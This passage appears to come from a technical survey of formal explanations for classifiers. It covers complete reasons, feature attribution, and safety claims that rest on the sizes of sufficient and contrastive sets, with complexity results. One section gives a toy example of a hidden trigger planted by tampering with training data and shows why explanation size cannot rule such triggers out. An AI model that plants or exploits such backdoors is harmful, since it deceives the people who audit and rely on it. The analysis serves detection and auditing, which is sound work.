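A stronger premise is that no subset-minimal explanation of the decision contains a spurious feature. We can establish it by deciding relevancy for each spurious feature or by listing all the subset-minimal explanations. With a list, we can reject the premise as soon as we find an explanation that contains a spurious feature, but we can confirm it only when the list is complete. A complete list can be impractically long, as in the majority vote example.

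Darwiche and Hirth avoid the list by computing what they call the complete reason, a single formula that combines all the subset-minimal explanations with OR. Suppose a classifier returns feature 1 if feature 3 is 1, and feature 2 otherwise. As a formula, this is

(x3 AND x1) OR (NOT x3 AND x2).

At (1, 1, 1), the method takes two steps. The first adds the case x1 AND x2, which doesn't change the function, because the output is 1 whenever both features are 1. The second deletes every case that needs a value the input doesn't have, which here is the one with NOT x3. The result is

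(x3 AND x1) OR (x1 AND x2),

and its two parts are the two subset-minimal explanations, {1, 3} and {1, 2}. Some older methods list only enough prime implicants to cover the function, so they can miss {1, 2}. If feature 2 were protected, they would miss the only sign in this decision that the classifier uses it.

The method takes linear time if the classifier is available as a suitable circuit, such as a decision diagram that tests features in a fixed order. A diagram for the majority vote over 21 features only has to track the vote count, so it needs at most 231 nodes, and the complete reason stays small even though there are 352,716 explanations. However, compiling a large neural network into such a circuit may be infeasible.

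When there are many explanations, *A Formal Framework for the Explanation of Finite Automata Decisions* (2026) considers showing the user either an explanation of the smallest size or a formal feature attribution, which scores each feature by the share of subset-minimal explanations that contain it. A feature that scores 1 is necessary, and one that scores 0 is irrelevant. In the pneumonia example, all three features score 1/2, so the scores reveal the hospital's mark, which the smallest explanation omits. Exact scores can be hard to compute. Capdevielle and Cifuentes prove that, even for a decision tree, counting the explanations that contain a given feature is as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula.

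They also propose a test for the whole model. A feature is useful if changing it alone can change the class of at least one input, and they prove that a feature is useful exactly when it is relevant for some decision. If a spurious feature isn't useful, it cannot appear in any subset-minimal explanation, so there is no need to list the explanations to check for it. The test takes polynomial time for decision trees but is coNP-hard for decision sets.

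For trees with yes-or-no features, a fast algorithm also counts the inputs for which a feature is necessary. Capdevielle and Cifuentes used this count to rank features in trees trained on a US census dataset to predict income, and race was among the least informative. A feature with a low count can still be necessary for some inputs, so the ranking alone doesn't rule out decisions that depend on race.

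Even a complete list of explanations containing only legitimate features doesn't show that the model uses those features sensibly. If a model refuses a loan because the applicant's income is too high, the only explanation can be {income}, which a bank is supposed to consider. Someone who knows about lending still has to check whether the applicant's income justifies the refusal.

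## Safety claims that rest on the size of an explanation

An expert can judge a model's reasons only if the explanation is short enough to read. Size also matters for claims about how easily someone could manipulate a decision. Write s for the number of features in a smallest sufficient set, and r for the number in a smallest contrastive set. A safety case might claim that:

- a reviewer can read the explanation, because some sufficient set has at most b features (s ≤ b)
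- no group of k or fewer features in the input forces the output by itself (s > k)
- no change to k or fewer features flips the decision (r > k)

If b and k are the same number, the first two claims contradict each other. A safety case can't correctly include both the claim that some explanation has at most seven features and the claim that no seven features force the decision. With b = 7 and k = 2, both claims hold if the smallest explanation has between three and seven features.

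### A reviewer can read and check the explanation

Any sufficient set with at most b features meets a budget of b, even if a smaller one exists. The smallest explanation therefore matters only when the deletion algorithm's output has more than b features.

Koriche and colleagues cite a short-term memory limit of seven, which we can apply to the number of features in an explanation. In the 2019 measurements by Ignatiev and colleagues, explanations from the deletion algorithm averaged fewer than seven features on three of the nine datasets. Searching for the smallest explanations brought the average under seven on only one more, spect, and left it above seven on the other five. That search helped more on the additive models from 2026, where it brought the averages for German Credit and HELOC within the limit.

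When the output exceeds the budget of b features, we need to know whether any sufficient set fits. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* proves that this question is Σ₂ᵖ-hard even for additive networks whose parts each read only a small, fixed number of features. Still, answering it can take less work than finding the smallest explanation. The implicit hitting set algorithm can stop as soon as its smallest hitting set has more than b features, because no sufficient set can then fit the budget.

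Even a short explanation usually covers too many inputs for a reviewer to confirm the guarantee by eye. The reviewer's job is to judge whether the features are good grounds for the decision.

### Whether people understand shorter explanations better

Bassan and colleagues call it a well-established principle that smaller explanations are easier to interpret, but experiments that vary explanation length only partly support this.

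*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) measured how much an explanation helps to predict a language model's answers to questions about a text. Each explanation listed the one, two or three parts of the text that mattered most. Longer lists led to better predictions when the parts were whole sentences, but not when they were single tokens (words or pieces of words), although the token explanations still helped. A longer explanation can therefore be more useful if each item means something by itself.

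*Explainable Distributed Constraint Optimization Problems* (2025), a paper about problems in which several agents have to coordinate their choices, reports a preference for shorter explanations. The researchers showed 130 people online why a scheduler had chosen certain times for two meetings. One group compared an explanation that cited two participants' preferences with one that cited three, and the other group compared two with four. Excluding three people who failed both attention checks, 41 of 64 people (64.1%) in the first group and 51 of 63 (81.0%) in the second found the shorter explanation easier to understand. The study didn't test whether they would have noticed a mistake in it.

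The shortest explanations can also be unintelligible. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020), four people classified 100 CIFAR-10 images with only 5% of the pixels visible, the ones that a network's prediction depended on most. They chose the right one of ten classes 19.2% of the time, compared with about 94% for full images. The networks were about as accurate on the 5% images as on the full ones. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) likewise questions how well its tiny pixel sets would work as explanations for people.

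Two explanations of the same size may not be equally clear. In *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026), participants compared pairs of optimal solutions to a combinatorial problem. They decided about 4% faster for each standard deviation of difference in how closely the two solutions followed a simple rule of thumb. This is only an analogy for classifiers, but it suggests that familiarity matters as well as size.

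Other studies give reasons to doubt that people check what they read:

- In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), an online study with artificial time series, people did not necessarily predict a model better when its explanations were more correct.
- In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), some people changed a correct prediction to a wrong one after reading an explanation, because it contained a plausible detail that didn't determine the model's answer.
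- In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), a study of clinical decision support, people took 36.0 seconds per case without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with a combined text and image explanation. They spent no more time on incorrect explanations than on correct ones.

None of these three studies varied the number of features in a sufficient set, so they don't tell us what the budget should be.

If the smallest explanation isn't the clearest, we can minimise total cost instead of size. Ignatiev and colleagues define abduction with a cost for each hypothesis, and set every cost to 1 to minimise the number of features. Suppose that in f = x1 OR (x2 AND x3), feature 1 is a credit index that reviewers can't interpret, while features 2 and 3 are income and debt. If feature 1 has a cost of 3 and the others have a cost of 1 each, the sufficient set with the lowest total cost is {2, 3}. The implicit hitting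 set algorithm finds it if each round computes a minimum-cost hitting set instead of a smallest one.

### No small group of features forces the output by itself

Anyone who controls the features in a small sufficient set can force the output. To show that no group of k or fewer features can do this, we need a lower bound on s greater than k. The size of a subset-minimal explanation is only an upper bound on s, so a ten-feature explanation doesn't rule out that two features force the output, as the example with 102 features showed.

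The claim is easier to refute than to prove. A single sufficient set with k or fewer features refutes it, no matter how we found the set or whether it is minimal. Running the deletion algorithm in several orders may find such a set, but failing to find one does not prove the claim.

Research on image classifiers appears to refute the claim for many networks. Carter and colleagues kept only the pixels that a network relied on most and replaced the rest with the average pixel value. On CIFAR-10, less than 5% of the pixels were enough, on average, for a network to predict the original class with at least 99% confidence. On the larger photographs of ImageNet, Inception v3 needed 9.14% for 90% confidence. In a picture of a pizza, most of the pixels kept showed the edge of the plate and the table. Kelly and colleagues tested 15 ImageNet models and required only that the predicted class stay the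 same. The average share of the image needed ranged from 5% for a ConvNext model to 25% for an Inception model.

But these sets don't necessarily guarantee the output, because the researchers tested them with only one replacement value for the missing pixels. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) shows how such a set can fail. A network recognised a ladybug from a small set of pixels, but when a few more pixels of the same photograph were restored (the paper gives both 10 and 20), it classified the image as a young newt. The restored image still contains every pixel in the set but gets a different class, so the set isn't sufficient.

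If the image with replaced pixels is an allowed input, every truly sufficient set passes the single-replacement test. The smallest set that passes the test therefore has at most s pixels, so any lower bound on its size is also a lower bound on s. A heuristic search gives only an upper bound on its size, which does not bound s.

A lower bound on explanation size that is proved within a perturbation ball also holds for the whole input space. But a small set of features that is sufficient within the ball may not be sufficient over the whole space, so it doesn't refute a lower bound for the whole space. If the class never changes within the ball, the empty set is sufficient there, so no positive lower bound holds in the ball.

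Any such bound applies to one trained network and may not hold after retraining. Carter and colleagues kept the 5% of each image that mattered most to one ResNet18, which classified 94.8% of the reduced images correctly. A second ResNet18, trained the same way from a different random start, classified only 25.8% correctly.

Kelly and colleagues suggest using the size of the pixel set as an extra check for wrong classifications. They found that the sets were slightly larger for misclassified images, by 2.6% on ImageNet. But Carter and colleagues found larger sets for correctly classified images on CIFAR-10, at every confidence level they tried. The two teams used different datasets and different tests of sufficiency, which may explain the disagreement. Until someone resolves it, set size is not a reliable warning sign of misclassification.

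### Triggers that the input does not contain

A sufficient set contains only values the input has, so the smallest one for a given input can't reveal a pattern the input lacks. Suppose a model has 23 yes-or-no features and accepts an input if at least 11 of the first 21 are 1, or if features 22 and 23 are both 1. Someone may have planted the second condition as a hidden trigger by tampering with the training data.

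When an input's first 21 features are 1 and its last two are 0, its smallest explanation has 11 features, so no ten of the input's features force acceptance. But anyone can get any input accepted by setting features 22 and 23 to 1.

Ordyniak and colleagues call such a pattern a global abductive explanation of a class. It fixes the values of some features so that every input with those values gets that class. Their example is a short decision list over the features x, y and z. The input (0, 0, 1) gets class 0, and {y, z} is its only explanation with at most two features. Setting x and y to 1 also forces class 0, but the input has neither of those values.

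The global explanations that Bassan and colleagues study use one set of features for all inputs. In the example with 23 features, a strict global explanation needs all 23, although the trigger uses only two.

If a pattern of feature values forces a class, its features form a sufficient set for every input that contains the pattern. Conversely, any sufficient set for an input, together with the input's values for those features, is a pattern that forces the input's class. The length of the shortest such pattern, or trigger, for a class is therefore the smallest value of s among all inputs in that class. Ruling out triggers of k or fewer features requires showing that s > k for every input in the class, not just for a sample.

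We can also check the patterns directly. With 23 yes-or-no features, there are 1,012 ways to choose two features and their values, and checking each takes one verifier query. With 784 pixels and 256 shades of grey, there are about 20 billion ways. For some models, we can quickly refute the claim that no short trigger exists. The conditions of any rule in a decision set force that rule's class, and the conditions on the path to any leaf of a decision tree force that leaf's class, so any short rule or path is a trigger.

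### No change to a few features flips the decision

The third claim requires a lower bound on r, the size of the smallest contrastive set, and a subset-minimal contrastive set doesn't provide one. When f = x1 AND (x2 OR x3) and all three features are 1, a tool may return {2, 3}, which is subset-minimal, even though changing feature 1 alone also flips the decision.

For a decision tree, the smallest contrastive set is the smallest of the leaf sets. In the four-feature tree from earlier, that is {1}, so changing feature 1 is enough to change the class, whereas a sufficient set must contain a feature from every leaf set. Barceló and colleagues also handle diagrams whose branches merge. Their algorithm works up from the leaves, computing for each node the fewest changes that lead to another class. This is the smaller of the number for the branch the input follows and one more than the number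 for the other branch.

For a linear model, we can change the features in order of importance until the decision flips. In the earlier model with score 3a + 2b + c and threshold 2.5, all three features are 1. Changing a leaves a score of 3, which is still above the threshold. Changing b as well leaves 1, which flips the decision, so r = 2.

Barceló and colleagues show, by a reduction from vertex cover, that finding the fewest features whose change flips a neural network's decision is NP-hard. Given a graph, a network with one feature per vertex can accept exactly the inputs that switch on at least one end of every edge. If the graph has any edges, this network rejects the all-zeros input, and a smallest set of features that flips that decision is a smallest vertex cover.

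| Model | Fewest changes that flip the decision | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|
| decision tree or free binary decision diagram | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| linear model | polynomial time | polynomial time |
| ReLU network | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

With 23 yes-or-no features, there are 2,047 ways to change one, two or three of them, so running the model on each changed input shows whether any of these changes flips the decision. But to show that no group of three features forces the output, we have to find a counterexample for each of the 1,771 groups. That means searching the 1,048,576 inputs that match the original on those three features for one that gets a different output.

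The problem can be hard even when only a few changes are allowed. Ordyniak and colleagues prove that it is W[2]-hard for decision sets and lists when the number of changes is the parameter. For networks with limited-precision weights, Barceló and colleagues show that the problem is harder with 36 layers than with 6 if certain parameterised complexity classes are distinct, as theorists expect.

The claim can hold only for particular inputs. If a model accepts one input and rejects another, we can turn the first into the second one feature at a time. The decision must flip at some step, and the input just before that step has r = 1. Robustness in a perturbation ball covers small changes to every feature instead of large changes to a few, and neither guarantee implies the other.

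A large smallest sufficient set limits how many features must change to flip a decision. If that set has s of the n features, no set of s − 1 features is sufficient, so changing only the other n − s + 1 can always flip the decision. The smallest number of changes that flips it, r, is therefore at most n − s + 1. A majority vote over 21 features reaches this limit when all of them are 1, because s and r are both 11.

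### Bounds in place of the exact minimum

These claims compare s or r with a threshold, so a lower and an upper bound can often settle them. Suppose an alarm sounds when a switch is on, at least three of five temperature sensors read high, and at least three of five pressure sensors read high. The switch is on and all ten sensors read high. The deletion algorithm keeps the switch and three sensors of each kind, whatever order it checks them in, so s is at most 7.

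The alarm goes silent if we turn off the switch, change three temperature sensors to low, or change three pressure sensors to low. One counterexample of each type gives three disjoint contrastive sets, so s is at least 3. Four more counterexamples, two for each kind of sensor, can raise the lower bound to 5. For example, the temperature sets {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {1, 4, 5} have no sensor in common, so we need at least two temperature sensors to hit all three, and the same works for pressure. Proving that s = 7 takes 21 counterexamples, one for the switch, ten for the sets of three temperature sensors and ten for the sets of three pressure sensors.

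| Claim | 3 counterexamples: s is 3 to 7 | 7 counterexamples: s is 5 to 7 | 21 counterexamples: s is 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some sufficient set has at most 7 readings | true | true | true |
| Some sufficient set has at most 5 readings | undecided | undecided | false |
| No 2 readings force the alarm | true | true | true |
| No 4 readings force the alarm | undecided | true | true |
| No 6 readings force the alarm | undecided | undecided | true |

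The saving can be much larger. For the majority vote over 21 features, proving that the smallest explanation has 11 features takes 352,716 counterexamples. Showing only that no seven features are sufficient takes at least 969, because each counterexample leaves at most ten features unchanged and so rules out at most 120 of the 116,280 sets of seven. About 5,200 well-chosen counterexamples are enough.

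An auditor can check the lower bound without a verifier by running the model on each counterexample. If the contrastive sets overlap, the auditor also needs proof that no smaller set hits them all. The upper bound still depends on the verifier.

The main argument against relying on bounds is that they may be too far apart to settle the claim. Disjoint contrastive sets never give a lower bound above 1 for the majority vote, and for neural networks even approximating the smallest size is Σ₂ᵖ-hard. Bounds may also fail to show which of two decisions has the smaller explanation, for example when they are 3 to 7 features for one and 5 to 9 for the other.

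A safety argument can also use bounds for the wrong kind of explanation. For dense additive models, *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* computes lower and upper bounds under its stricter condition. The upper bound also holds for ordinary explanations, but the lower bound may not.

The paper's example has three yes-or-no features and the input (1, 0, 1). The model adds two parts, one that depends on features 1 and 2 and one that depends on features 2 and 3, and accepts if the total is at least 0. With features 1 and 3 fixed at 1, the parts contribute −2 and 3 if feature 2 is 0, and 3 and −2 if it is 1. The total is 1 either way, so {1, 3} is sufficient. Under the stricter condition, feature 2 can be 0 in the first part and 1 in the second, which gives a total of −4, so {1, 3} fails.

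Suppose also that the first part contributes −10 whenever feature 1 is 0, and the second contributes −10 whenever feature 3 is 0. Then no pair other than features 1 and 3 is sufficient, so the smallest set under the stricter condition has all three features. A safety case that used three as a lower bound would claim that no two features force the output, although features 1 and 3 do.
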